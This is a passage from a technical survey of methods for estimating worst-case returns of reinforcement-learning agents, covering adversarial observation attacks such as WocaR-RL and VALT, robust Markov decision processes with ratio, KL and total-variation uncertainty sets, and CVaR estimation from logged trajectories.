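Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by defining reachable actions for the deterministic policy that runs in tests. If the driver on the road always takes the most probable action, it steers at every observation within the budget, because the probability of steering never falls below 0.7. Steering is then the only reachable action, and the worst-case value is 10. The correct value for the random policy is 1.89, so 0 is wrong for both policies.

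### An attacker that pays a penalty

Virtual alternative training (VALT), by Nakanishi and colleagues, keeps the agent's randomness and changes the attacker. It builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that rewards the agent for keeping its actions random. The attacker is also random. In each state $s$, it draws a false observation from a distribution $\nu(\hat s|s)$, and it is penalized more the further this distribution departs from a fixed prior $p(\hat s|s)$. The prior is uniform over the observations within the budget, and the attacker may use only those observations.

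If we leave out SAC's reward for randomness, which Nakanishi and colleagues say is not essential to the argument, the value of a state is

$$V(s) = \min_\nu \Big\{\mathbb E_{\hat s \sim \nu}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a|\hat s)\,Q(s,a)\Big] + \lambda\,D(\nu\,\|\,p)\Big\}.$$

Here $D$ measures how far $\nu$ is from the prior, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The critic's target is again the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The soft attacker approaches the worst attacker as $\lambda$ approaches zero and approaches random noise as $\lambda$ grows.

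A learned attacker normally needs its own value function, which predicts how much damage each false observation will do in the long run. Nakanishi and colleagues prove that the agent's critic already contains this information. The attacker's reward is the agent's reward with the opposite sign. If the attacker shows $\hat s$ in state $s$, the agent draws an action from $\pi(\cdot|\hat s)$, and the attacker's expected return is

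$$Q_{\text{att}}(s,\hat s) = -\sum_a \pi(a|\hat s)\,Q(s,a).$$

To see why, suppose the attacker's value in every next state is the negative of the agent's. For each action, the attacker then expects $-r$ now and $-\gamma V(s')$ later, which add up to $-Q(s,a)$. Averaging over the agent's actions gives the formula. Maximising this quantity minus the penalty is the same as minimising the agent's value plus the penalty, so the attacker's value in the present state is also the negative of the agent's. Nakanishi and colleagues show that if the agent's operator is a contraction, so is the attacker's, and that the two converge to values that are negatives of each other.

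On the road, with the ordinary worst attacker, steering has an action value of 2.70 and drifting has an action value of 0. For the attacker, showing the true observation therefore has a value of $-0.9 \times 2.70 = -2.43$, and showing the most damaging one has a value of $-0.7 \times 2.70 = -1.89$. An analyst can value any other false observation the same way, by running the policy on it and averaging the critic's values for the resulting actions.

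This result assumes that the attacker's value function is an average of some function of the agent's actions. The best soft attacker always satisfies this assumption, though Nakanishi and colleagues acknowledge that it may look restrictive. An attacker that alters the observations can have an effect only through the agent's actions.

### Two ways to compute the soft attacker

The first method, VALT-SOFT, measures the distance from the prior by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. The minimisation then has an exact solution:

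$$\nu^*(\hat s|s) = \frac{p(\hat s|s)\,\exp\big(-V(s,\hat s)/\lambda\big)}{Z(s)}, \qquad V(s,\hat s) = \sum_a \pi(a|\hat s)\,Q(s,a),$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Observations that lead to worse actions get exponentially more probability. Substituting this solution gives the value

$$V(s) = -\lambda \log \mathbb E_{\hat s \sim p}\big[\exp\big(-V(s,\hat s)/\lambda\big)\big].$$

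The operator is still a contraction. Raising every action value by $d$ raises this expression by exactly $d$, and raising only some of them by $d$ raises it by at most $d$. If two estimates of the action values differ by at most $d$, the resulting state values therefore also differ by at most $d$, and discounting shrinks that difference.

Suppose the attacker on the road can show either the true observation or the most damaging one, and the prior gives each a probability of one half. The value is 1.91 with $\lambda = 0.01$, close to the worst case of 1.89. It rises to 2.08 with $\lambda = 0.1$ and 2.66 with $\lambda = 1$, and it approaches 2.86, the value under random noise, as $\lambda$ grows. With $\lambda = 1$, the soft attacker shows the damaging observation about two thirds of the time, and the agent's expected return against it is 2.48. The value of 2.66 is higher because it includes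 the penalty.

The distribution $\nu^*$ is difficult to sample when observations have many dimensions, so Nakanishi and colleagues train a network to approximate it. The network generates false observations for states from the replay buffer, and training favours varied observations for which the critic predicts low returns. The network is still a trained attacker, but it learns from the critic and needs no environment steps of its own. Resetting and retraining it every 1,000 to 2,000 steps was slightly more stable than updating it after every environment step. In their experiments, $\lambda$ lies between 2 and 8, while the discounted returns are typically about 300 to 500.

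The second method, VALT-EPS, comes from a broader family of distance measures. At one extreme, the best attacker puts a high probability on the single worst observation and spreads the rest almost evenly over the others. Nakanishi and colleagues approximate this attacker with one that shows the worst observation with probability $\kappa$ and otherwise draws one from the uniform prior. On the road, the value is 2.86 when $\kappa$ is 0, 2.31 when it is 0.5, and 1.89 when it is 1. They raise $\kappa$ gradually from 0 to 1 during training.

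VALT-EPS searches for the worst observation without an attacker network. It takes two steps of projected gradient descent from a random starting point, using the average of SAC's two critics. To keep the search simple, it evaluates only the mean action at each observation and ignores the reward for randomness. A search this short may well miss the worst observation, which would make the target too high.

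VALT and WocaR-RL therefore tend to err in opposite directions. With exact calculations, WocaR-RL's estimate is never above the worst-case return, because it uses a larger action set. In VALT, the penalty is never negative, so the soft value without SAC's entropy term is never below the worst-case return. Only WocaR-RL's estimate can serve as a lower bound for someone who wants a cautious estimate.

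The VALT operators work with any recorded transitions, but Nakanishi and colleagues collected part of their training data while the agent acted on altered observations. VALT-SOFT used the soft attacker to alter them, and VALT-EPS used uniform noise. Altering half of the observations generally worked well. When all observations were altered, VALT-SOFT failed on the simulated robot Ant, which the researchers attribute to excessive pessimism. VALT avoids the extra environment steps that a separately trained attacker needs, but the experiments do not show how well it would do with ordinary training data alone.

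### Different errors from those of reweighting

A worst-case critic avoids several errors of the reweighting formula that Andam and colleagues use. In the bridge example, the formula relies on the nominal ranking and gives an estimate of 4.9, while an exact worst-case critic ranks the bridges by their values under attack and gives the correct 2.1. In the coin-toss example, regression averages the lucky and unlucky rewards and gives the correct estimate of 1. The critic also doesn't need constructed probabilities that might not add up to 1.

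The critic has no product of weights, but it has bootstrapping error instead. Bootstrapping means learning from targets that contain the learner's own predictions, so an error in the value of one state spreads to the states before it. Suppose the trained critic differs from its own one-step target by at most $\delta$ for every state and action. Its largest error $e$ then satisfies $e \le \delta + \gamma e$, and therefore

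$$e \le \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, the final error can be 100 times the one-step error. This factor is large, but it is far smaller than the mean squared weight of 3 million for the six-motor robot, and it does not grow exponentially with trajectory length.

Making $\delta$ small everywhere is difficult because the training loss measures the error only at recorded states and actions, and only on average. The exponential lower bounds of Wang and colleagues show that this limitation can matter even when the function class contains the correct values.

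The gap causes harm most directly through extrapolation. The minimum in the target may require the value of an action that nobody has taken in that state. The log of the driver who drifts only under attack contains no drifting, so a critic that stores its values in a table never updates the value of drifting. If all the values start at 0, the estimate is 1.89, which happens to be correct beside the ditch, but if they all start at 10, the estimate stays at 10. In both cases the data are the same and the training loss goes to zero.

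A neural network estimates the values of unrecorded actions by generalising from nearby recorded ones. If all recorded actions were safe, it will probably predict that slightly different ones are safe too, and it can miss a sudden drop such as the edge of a ditch. It may also give an unrecorded action a value that is far too low, and the minimum then selects that action. A low average importance weight can be a sign of gaps in the recorded actions, which can exist even when the training loss is low.

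The states in the replay buffer can also differ from those the current policy would visit. Nakanishi and colleagues describe this mismatch as a key remaining challenge. Old transitions are still correct, but a buffer full of easy driving contains little information about what happens after several successful attacks.

They also transferred WocaR-RL's worst-case critic to SAC and tested two ways of including it in the policy update. The combination learned well on two small tasks and early in training on four simulated robots. As the attack budget increased, performance fell sharply and training collapsed on all four robots, even with tighter bounds than interval bound propagation provides.

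Nakanishi and colleagues suspect that a feedback loop caused the collapse. The policy update did not expose the agent to altered observations, so the agent did not learn to act well on them. Its reachable actions then became worse, the critic's targets fell, and the next policy update relied on still lower values. They saw something similar on Ant when they removed the attacker from the policy update in VALT-EPS. This hypothesis fits with how a bootstrapped minimum propagates errors, but the collapse could have other causes. The critic was more stable in PPO, where WocaR-RL combines it with the usual advantage estimate.

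### Predicted values against attacked rewards

Liang and colleagues compared their critic's predictions with the rewards that agents earned under attack in two simulated robot tasks, Walker2d and Ant. They tested agents trained with ordinary PPO, with PPO plus a penalty on sensitivity to false observations, and with WocaR-RL. Every 20 training iterations, they attacked the agents and recorded the worst reward. In the strongest attack, PA-AD, a learned attacker chooses a direction in which to push the agent's action, and a second step searches for a false observation that pushes the action that way.

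The predictions followed the same trend as the attacked rewards, but on a different scale. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to reward normalisation, the common practice of rescaling rewards during training to stabilise learning. They conclude from the comparison that the estimate is effective.

The matching trend supports only the weaker conclusion that the critic can indicate whether an agent is becoming more robust, which is useful for training. But most measures of performance rise while an agent learns, so two rising curves are limited evidence of this. A harder test is an agent whose nominal return rises while its attacked return stays low. The plots include ordinary PPO, which is often fragile in this way, but Liang and colleagues report no numerical measure of agreement for any agent.

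The difference in scale also leaves the claim of a lower bound untested. A comparison with trained attackers, like the one suggested above for the reweighting estimates, would first require converting the predictions back into units of reward.

Nakanishi and colleagues' experiments give some indirect evidence about VALT's critics. One of their attacks needs no training. It follows the gradient of the agent's own critic for ten steps to find an observation with a low predicted value. They tested two versions of VALT on four robots, and in four of the eight cases this attack lowered the agent's score more than any other, including attackers trained by reinforcement learning. It was never the strongest attack on ordinary SAC, whose critic learns nominal values.

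This suggests that the VALT critics are fairly good at identifying harmful observations. However, both the agents and the critics differ, and a trained attacker can fail because its training went badly. The attack uses only the critic's ranking of observations, so it would work equally well if every predicted return were too high by the same amount.

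## Worst-case dynamics estimated from nominal transitions

When the dynamics change, the worst case is a minimum over the probabilities of the next state, rather than over the agent's next action as it is when an attacker falsifies observations. The log, however, contains samples only from the nominal kernel. Shi and Chi (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, credit the basic equations of the robust Markov decision process to Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005).

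For an uncertainty set $\mathcal P$, the worst-case return of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \mathbb E_{\pi,P}\big[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots\big].$$

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes this as a game in which the designer commits to a policy and an adversary then picks one transition kernel from a set. The kernel stays the same for the whole trajectory. The shape of the set largely determines how hard it is to compute the minimum return.

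### A separate worst case for every state and action

An uncertainty set is rectangular if the adversary can choose the next-state probabilities for each state and action separately, so that a choice in one place never restricts the choices elsewhere. The set is then a product of smaller sets $\mathcal P_{s,a}$, and the worst-case action values satisfy a one-step equation:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,Q(s,a).$$

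An analyst who knows the set can solve this equation by repeated substitution, as with the worst-attack operator. The resulting single kernel is the worst one from every starting state. A looser condition, s-rectangularity, lets the choices for different actions in the same state depend on each other. According to *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023), some memoryless policy is still optimal under this condition, but it may have to randomise.

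The separate choices that a rectangular set allows are often unrealistic. Suppose a car has to pass two stretches of road. A wind from the left blows it into the ditch 30 per cent of the time on the first stretch and 10 per cent on the second, and a wind from the right does the reverse. If the wind never changes direction, the car gets through with probability $0.7\times0.9=0.63$, whichever way it blows. A rectangular set lets the wind change direction between the stretches, which lowers the worst-case probability to $0.7\times0.7=0.49$. A rectangular set that contains every realistic kernel never overstates the worst-case return, but can understate it badly.

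The difference is larger in one of Grand-Clément's examples. An agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One leads to a state with a reward of 1 and the other to a state with a reward of 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which. If it picks at random every time, its expected return with a discount factor of 0.9 is 2.37, whichever action is better. An agent with memory can try one action, observe the result and choose correctly from then on, which guarantees 4.29. The best policy may therefore need memory when the set isn't rectangular. If this set were made rectangular, the adversary could choose each action's outcome separately and send both to the state with a reward of 0, so every policy would have a worst-case return of 0.

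Without rectangularity, evaluating even a single fixed policy can be intractable. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Goh and coauthors that starts from a hard puzzle, deciding whether a round trip on a map of towns and one-way roads can visit every town exactly once, and turns it into an evaluation problem. Imagine an agent that makes no decisions and earns 1 whenever it is in its home town. The adversary sets the probability of taking each road, but the probabilities on the roads into each town must add up to 1, as must those on the roads out of it. This constraint links the towns and prevents the average time between visits home from exceeding the number of towns. The adversary can push the agent's return down to the lowest value this allows exactly when the full round trip exists. A fast method for evaluating the agent would therefore solve the puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists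 believe is impossible.

*Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) explains that the difficulty remains when the uncertainty set is a convex polyhedron. One known hardness proof relies on several linear constraints at once, so it does not directly cover the sets studied in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), which have a single constraint on the total change across all states. The estimators in the rest of this section choose the worst case separately for each state-action pair.

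### A closed form for bounded probability ratios

The uncertainty set of Bennett and colleagues, which limits each transition's probability to between $1/\Lambda$ and $\Lambda$ times its nominal value, is rectangular, and the minimum in the one-step equation has a closed form. Let $v(s')$ be the value of the next state, averaged over the policy's actions there, and let $\tau=1/(\Lambda+1)$. Then

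$$\min_{U}\ \mathbb E_U[v(s')]=\frac1\Lambda\,\mathbb E_P[v(s')]+\Big(1-\frac1\Lambda\Big)\,\text{CVaR}_\tau[v(s')],$$

where both terms on the right use the nominal kernel $P$. The CVaR here is the average over the worst next states after a single step, not over the worst whole returns, which the next section covers.

The formula comes from the adversary's best strategy, which is to multiply the nominal probabilities of the worst next states by $\Lambda$ and all the others by $1/\Lambda$. This puts as much probability as possible on the worst states. The new probabilities add up to 1 if the worst states have a total nominal probability of exactly $\tau$, because $\tau\Lambda+(1-\tau)/\Lambda=1$.

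For example, let $\Lambda=2$, and suppose the next state has a value of 0 with probability 0.1 and a value of 10 with probability 0.9, so the mean is 9. Since $\tau$ is one third, the CVaR averages over the worst third of the probability, which is 0.1 from the bad outcome and 0.233 from the good one. This gives $(0.1\times0+0.233\times10)/0.333=7$. The robust value is therefore $\tfrac12\times9+\tfrac12\times7=8$, which is also the mean when the probability of the bad outcome is doubled to 0.2.

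The damage compounds over time, as it does with attacks on observations. Suppose the car earns a reward of 1 for each step it begins on the road, the driver always steers, and steering fails one time in ten. With a discount factor of 0.9, the nominal value satisfies $V=1+0.9\times0.9\,V$, so $V=5.26$. With $\Lambda=2$, the worst-case failure probability is 0.2 and the equation becomes $V=1+0.9\times0.8\,V$. The worst-case value is therefore 3.57, which is 32 per cent lower.

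### Three fitted functions and a correction

The closed form needs a mean and a CVaR for every state and action, but in a large environment the log usually contains at most one transition from each. Regression can estimate the mean by pooling similar states. To estimate the CVaR in the same way, Bennett and colleagues write it as an average that depends on a threshold $\beta$:

$$\text{CVaR}_\tau[v]=\max_\beta\Big\{\beta+\frac1\tau\,\mathbb E_P\big[\min(v(s')-\beta,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

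The best threshold is the $\tau$-quantile, the point below which a fraction $\tau$ of the next values lie.

Their first algorithm, robust fitted Q-evaluation, starts with a value of 0 everywhere and works in rounds, using a fresh portion of the log each time. On the first half of the portion, it estimates the quantile $\beta(s,a)$ of the current next-state values. On the second half, it fits a new action-value function to the targets

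$$y=r+\gamma\Big[\frac{v(s')}\Lambda+\Big(1-\frac1\Lambda\Big)\Big(\beta+\frac{\min(v(s')-\beta,0)}\tau\Big)\Big].$$

In the example with next values of 0 and 10, the quantile is 10. The expression in square brackets is 10 for a good transition and −10 for a bad one. No state has a value of −10, but the average is $0.9\times10-0.1\times10=8$, which is correct.

The right threshold maximises the CVaR expression, so a wrong one can only lower it. A threshold of 8 instead of 10 would give a robust value of 7.3. When the next values vary smoothly, the expression is flat near its maximum, so a small error in the threshold has an effect proportional to the square of the error. Quantile regression can therefore converge fairly slowly without harming the result much.

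Errors in the fitted action values are more serious, because they pass directly into the estimate. Correcting them requires a third function, the worst-case visitation ratio $w(s,a)$, which is how often the agent would visit a state and action under the worst kernel divided by how often they occur in the log. The first two functions determine the worst kernel. If $\Lambda=2$, each recorded transition to a next state whose value is at or below the threshold gets a weight of 2, and every other transition gets a weight of ½. Under the correct ratio, visits to each state equal the starts there plus the discounted, reweighted arrivals. The algorithm looks for a ratio that satisfies this balance while using another function to find violations.

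Apart from a scale factor, the final estimate is

$$\hat V=\hat V(s_0)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(s_i,a_i)\,\big[y_i-\hat Q(s_i,a_i)\big].$$

This has the same structure as the doubly robust estimator, with the visitation ratio in place of the product of weights.

The road on which steering fails one time in ten shows how the errors cancel. Suppose the critic gives the road a value of 4 instead of 3.57. The average target for a transition from the road is then $1+0.9\times0.8\times4=3.88$, which is 0.12 below the critic's value. Under the worst kernel, the car spends 3.57 discounted steps on the road, so the correction is $-0.12\times3.57=-0.43$, and the estimate is exactly 3.57. If the estimated number of visits is also 10 per cent too high, the correction is −0.47 and the estimate is 3.53, which is only 1.2 per cent too low even though the critic's value is 12 per cent too high.

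In general, the squares of the errors in $\hat Q$ and $\beta$ also contribute, because these functions determine which next states count as bad. If all the errors shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, the estimate's error shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, the usual rate for an average. With 10,000 transitions, errors of 0.1 in the fitted functions add roughly 0.01 to the estimate's error. The algorithm fits the functions on one part of the log and computes the average on another, so overfitting does not distort the correction.

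### Valid and sharp intervals

Under these conditions, the estimate is approximately normally distributed in large samples, and Bennett and colleagues prove that no other estimator in a broad class has a lower asymptotic variance. Subtracting 1.64 standard errors from the estimate gives a 95 per cent lower confidence limit.

A lower bound is valid if it never exceeds the worst-case value over the uncertainty set, and sharp if it equals that value. The estimator is sharp in large samples when the action values, threshold and visitation ratio all converge to the truth at the required rates. Bennett and colleagues also prove that it remains valid in two cases where some of these functions are wrong. In the first, the action values are correct, and errors in the threshold or visitation ratio can only lower the expected estimate. In the second, the threshold is wrong, but the action values solve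 the recursion exactly for that threshold. In the road example, setting the threshold to 0 everywhere removes the CVaR term, so the equation becomes $V=1+0.9\times0.45\,V$. Its solution, 1.68, is a valid lower bound but less than half the sharp value of 3.57.

Neither case covers an arbitrary error in the critic. If the critic's value for the road is 4 and the estimated number of visits is 10 per cent too low, the estimate is 3.61, slightly above the true worst case.

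The confidence limit also accounts only for sampling error. The analyst chooses $\Lambda$, and a log from the nominal environment contains no information about how much the environment will change. A limit computed with $\Lambda=2$ gives no guarantee for a road where steering is three times as likely to fail.

### A simulation with a known answer

Bennett and colleagues tested the estimator in an environment where they could calculate the worst kernel exactly. The state is a number between 0 and 5, and rewards are highest near 0. One action pulls the state towards 0 but carries a small penalty, and the other lets it drift. Lower states are always better, so the worst kernel shifts as much probability as allowed to the highest next states. The target policy pulls the state towards 0 when it is at least 2. The policy that collected the data used a threshold of 1.5 and took the opposite action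 5 per cent of the time.

In each of ten repetitions, the researchers used 10,000 transitions to fit the functions and another 10,000 to compute the estimates. The table gives typical errors, which are the square roots of the mean squared errors they report. They scaled the policy values to between 0 and 1.

| $\Lambda$ | Action values only | Visitation ratio only | Combined estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
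| 1 | 0.015 | 0.052 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.064 | 0.060 | 0.057 |
| 4 | 0.099 | 0.118 | 0.093 |
| 8 | 0.079 | 0.229 | 0.076 |

The combined estimator has the smallest error in every row, but its advantage is large only when $\Lambda=1$, which is ordinary evaluation without any change in the dynamics. Its mean squared error there is about one fiftieth of that from action values alone. For larger values of $\Lambda$, its error is only 9 to 20 per cent lower, and these differences are small compared with the variation between repetitions. An error of 0.057 is large for an average over 10,000 transitions, which suggests that errors in the fitted functions still dominate and that the sample is too small for the theory's fast rate to apply.

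The researchers fitted the functions five times on each dataset and kept the 80th percentile of the five estimates, because poorly optimised fits tend to give values that are too low. The theory does not cover this extra step. The comparison measures the accuracy of the point estimates, not how often the confidence intervals contain the true value.

The method was also applied to a simulator of sepsis treatment built from hospital records, with 46 measurements per patient and 24 possible treatments. The reward is 1 when a patient recovers, 0 when a patient dies and 0.5 while treatment continues. With unchanged dynamics ($\Lambda=1$), the true value of the tested policy is about 0.532. The combined estimator gave a median of 0.532 over five runs, compared with 0.546 for action values alone and 0.386 for the visitation ratio alone. The combined estimate fell to 0.515 for $\Lambda=2$ and 0.338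 for $\Lambda=4$. The true worst-case values are unknown, but a larger uncertainty set cannot raise them. The estimate from the visitation ratio alone rose from 0.386 at $\Lambda=1$ to 0.534 at $\Lambda=2$, so at least one of these two estimates must be wrong.

### Other ways to limit the change

Many papers limit the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the altered and nominal probabilities instead of their ratio. A distribution $p$ over next states is in the set if

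$$\sum_{s'}p(s')\log\frac{p(s')}{P(s'|s,a)}\le\sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ is the budget. Shi and Chi use the dual form of the minimum, which again involves only the nominal kernel:

$$\min_p\ \mathbb E_p[V(s')]=\max_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{-\lambda\log\mathbb E_P\big[e^{-V(s')/\lambda}\big]-\lambda\sigma\Big\}.$$

The worst distribution multiplies the nominal probability of each next state by a factor proportional to $e^{-V(s')/\lambda}$, which grows exponentially as the state's value falls. The budget determines $\lambda$. The soft attacker in VALT-SOFT reweights false observations in the same way, but with a $\lambda$ set by the designer.

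In the example with next values of 0 and 10, a budget of about 0.044 lets the adversary double the probability of the bad outcome. The best $\lambda$ is 12.3, and the formula gives $8.55-0.55=8$, the same robust value as $\Lambda=2$. Making an outcome of probability $q$ certain requires a budget of $\log(1/q)$, which is $\log 10\approx2.3$ for the bad outcome in this example.

A third kind of set limits the total variation distance, which is the amount of probability the adversary moves from some next states to others. Each of the three budgets in the table below lets the adversary double a 10 per cent risk of failure, but their effects on rarer failures differ greatly.

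| Highest allowed risk of failure | Nominal risk 10% | Nominal risk 0.1% | Never occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio, $\Lambda=2$ | 20% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Kullback–Leibler, $\sigma=0.044$ | 20% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Total variation, $\rho=0.1$ | 20% | 10.1% | 10% |

The choice of set matters as much as the size of the budget. Kullback–Leibler sets, like ratio sets, exclude any failure that has zero probability under the nominal dynamics. A total variation set with a large enough budget includes the wet road even if steering never fails on the dry one, but the analyst then needs to know how bad an unseen outcome would be, which cannot be estimated from transitions out of the present state.

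### Robust fitted Q-iteration

Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data*, deal with the missing number by assuming that the environment has a fail state. An agent that enters this state stays there and earns nothing, like a robot that has fallen over and can't get up. If no reward is negative, the fail state has the lowest possible value, 0. The worst case over a total variation set is then

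$$\min_p\ \mathbb E_p[V(s')]=\max_{\eta\ge0}\Big\{(1-\rho)\,\eta-\mathbb E_P\big[\max(\eta-V(s'),\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The adversary moves probability $\rho$ from the best next states to the fail state. With $\rho=0.1$ and next values of 0 and 10 that have probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, the best $\eta$ is 10 and the result is $9-1=8$. If the next value is always 10, the result is 9, even though the log contains no failures.

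Finding the best $\eta$ separately for each state and action would take too long in a large environment. Robust fitted Q-iteration instead trains a function $g(s,a)$ to predict it, using a single loss averaged over all recorded transitions. In each round, it fits $g$ to the current action values and then fits new action values to the targets

$$r+\gamma\big[(1-\rho)\,g(s,a)-\max\big(g(s,a)-V(s'),\,0\big)\big].$$

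The method is designed to find a robust policy, so $V(s')$ is the value of the best action in the next state. If $V(s')$ is replaced with the average value over a fixed policy's actions, the same recursion estimates that policy's worst-case return.

Panaganti and colleagues prove that the learned policy comes close to the best robust one, given enough data and suitable function classes. The log must cover every state and action that any policy would visit often under the nominal kernel. The part of their error bound that depends on the sample size $N$ is

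$$\frac{16}{\rho\,(1-\gamma)^3}\sqrt{\frac{18\,C\log(2|\mathcal F||\mathcal G|/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $C$ measures coverage, $|\mathcal F|$ and $|\mathcal G|$ are the sizes of the two function classes, and $\delta$ sets the probability that the bound fails. The formula is useful for showing which quantities matter but not for planning. With a discount factor of 0.99, $\rho=0.1$, perfect coverage and a logarithm of 20, it takes about $10^{17}$ transitions to guarantee an error below 10 on a scale from 0 to 100. The bound also tends to infinity as $\rho$ approaches 0, where the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning, so it must be loose for small budgets.

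Panaganti and colleagues trained agents on data from one simulator and tested them in altered versions of it. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, they changed the force of the pushes and disturbed the agent's actions. In Hopper, which simulates a one-legged robot, they changed the stiffness of a leg joint. As the changes grew, returns fell more slowly with their method than with ordinary fitted Q-iteration. In Cartpole, their method performed about as well as an earlier robust method that needs data from several simulators. These tests compare policies and do not check whether the predicted worst-case values are accurate.

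### How many transitions are enough

Shi and Chi study Kullback–Leibler sets in environments with finitely many states and actions. Their algorithm estimates the nominal kernel by counting transitions and then repeatedly applies the dual formula. After each application, it subtracts a penalty from the value of every state-action pair, which is larger for pairs with fewer transitions in the log. This penalty makes the algorithm pessimistic about gaps in the data, in addition to the pessimism about changes in the environment that comes from taking the minimum over kernels.

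To find a policy whose worst-case return is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible, the algorithm needs a number of transitions on the order of

$$\frac{S\,C_{\text{rob}}}{P_{\min}\,(1-\gamma)^4\,\sigma^2\,\epsilon^2},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors and assuming that $\epsilon$ is small. Here $S$ is the number of states, and $P_{\min}$ is the smallest positive transition probability that the best robust policy meets under the nominal kernel. The coefficient $C_{\text{rob}}$ measures how well the log covers the states and actions that this policy would visit under any kernel in the set. The log does not need to cover anything else. According to Shi and Chi, two earlier analyses required full coverage and gave bounds that grow exponentially with $1/(1-\gamma)$.

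They also prove lower bounds, which apply to every algorithm. When the budget is close to $\log(1/P_{\min})$, at which the adversary can make the rarest outcome certain, any method needs on the order of

$$\frac{S\,C_{\text{rob}}}{P_{\min}\,(1-\gamma)^2\,\sigma^2\,\epsilon^2}$$

transitions in the hardest environments. This matches the upper bound except for a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 for a discount factor of 0.99. When the budget is below about $1-\gamma$, the lower bound is $S\,C_{\text{rob}}/((1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2)$, so robust learning is at least as hard as ordinary learning from a log.

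The factor $1/P_{\min}$ reflects the adversary's ability to amplify rare events. With a budget of only 0.044, it can make a failure with probability 0.1 per cent about 21 times as likely. An analyst whose log contains no such failures would miss this effect, because the estimated kernel would assign those failures zero probability.

Shi and Chi review several results that appeared after the first version of their paper. One shows that, for small budgets, the number of samples need not depend on the budget, although its dependence on the rarest transition is worse. Others give near-optimal bounds for total variation and chi-square sets, which differ greatly between the two. Most of this later work assumes a simulator that can sample from any state and action, which a log of ordinary training cannot do.

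Shi and Chi tested their algorithm on a gambler who bets on coin flips until reaching 50 units, going broke or making 100 bets. The coin came up heads 60 per cent of the time in the training data. A budget of 0.01 includes coins whose probability of heads is as low as about 53 per cent, and a budget of 0.2 includes coins as low as about 29 per cent. The ordinary optimal policy won more often than the robust policies when the test coin was similar to the training coin, but the robust policies did much better when the probability of heads was below about 50 per cent. With small samples, the algorithm also learned better policies with its penalty for missing data than without it.

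### Disagreement between learned models

Another way to construct an uncertainty set is to train several models of the environment on the same log. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses such an ensemble in an algorithm called RRPI, which updates the critic each time with the model that gives the lowest one-step target. The target is close to nominal where the log contains many similar transitions, because the models' predictions mostly match, but it falls where there are few and the predictions differ.

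RRPI also uses a Kullback–Leibler divergence, but between successive policies rather than between kernels. It penalizes each new policy for differing from the last, which makes the joint problem of choosing a policy and a kernel easier to solve. Lin and colleagues prove that the critic's update is a contraction and that repeating the procedure never lowers the worst-case return over the set. These proofs assume exact calculations, but the implementation uses neural networks and a handful of models.

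They tested RRPI on D4RL, a collection of recorded data from simulated robots, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Of eight methods, RRPI had the highest average score on four of the 12 datasets for the HalfCheetah and Hopper robots. It scored 109.4 on medium-quality Hopper data, where the next best method scored 107.4. It scored 90.7 on expert HalfCheetah data, well below the best result of 107.2.

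D4RL scores come from the same simulators that produced the data, so they measure how well a method handles gaps in the log, not how it performs after the environment changes. The ensemble's estimate of the worst case has the same limitation, because its spread represents uncertainty about the nominal kernel. With enough data, all the models should converge to that kernel, and the worst case over the ensemble would then equal the nominal return, even if the road later became more slippery. With a fixed $\Lambda$, $\sigma$ or $\rho$, the set does not shrink as the log grows, but someone has to choose its size using knowledge from outside the log.

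## Estimating the lower tail of the return

CVaR measures how badly an agent can do by chance alone. If the policy under study generated the log, the analyst can estimate CVaR just by averaging the lowest recorded returns. For any other policy, including the same agent under a given attack, the analyst has to reweight the log first.

### Weighting the count instead of the return

Multiplying each return by its importance weight gives the right mean but the wrong distribution, since the products can lie far outside the range of possible returns. Chandak and colleagues leave the return alone and let the weight determine how much the trajectory counts. For $n$ trajectories with returns $G_i$ and weights $w_i$, they estimate the probability of a return of at most $\nu$ as

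$$\hat F(\nu)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\mathbf 1\{G_i\le\nu\},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. They prove that this estimate is unbiased for every $\nu$ and that its largest error over all values of $\nu$ goes to zero as the log grows. The method needs coverage and recorded action probabilities but not the Markov property. It even allows the behaviour policy to use information that the target policy lacks. Its variance still grows exponentially with the horizon.

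The $\alpha$-quantile is the lowest recorded return at which $\hat F$ reaches $\alpha$, and CVaR is the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the estimated probability. Suppose a log contains five trajectories:

| Return | Weight | Estimated probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

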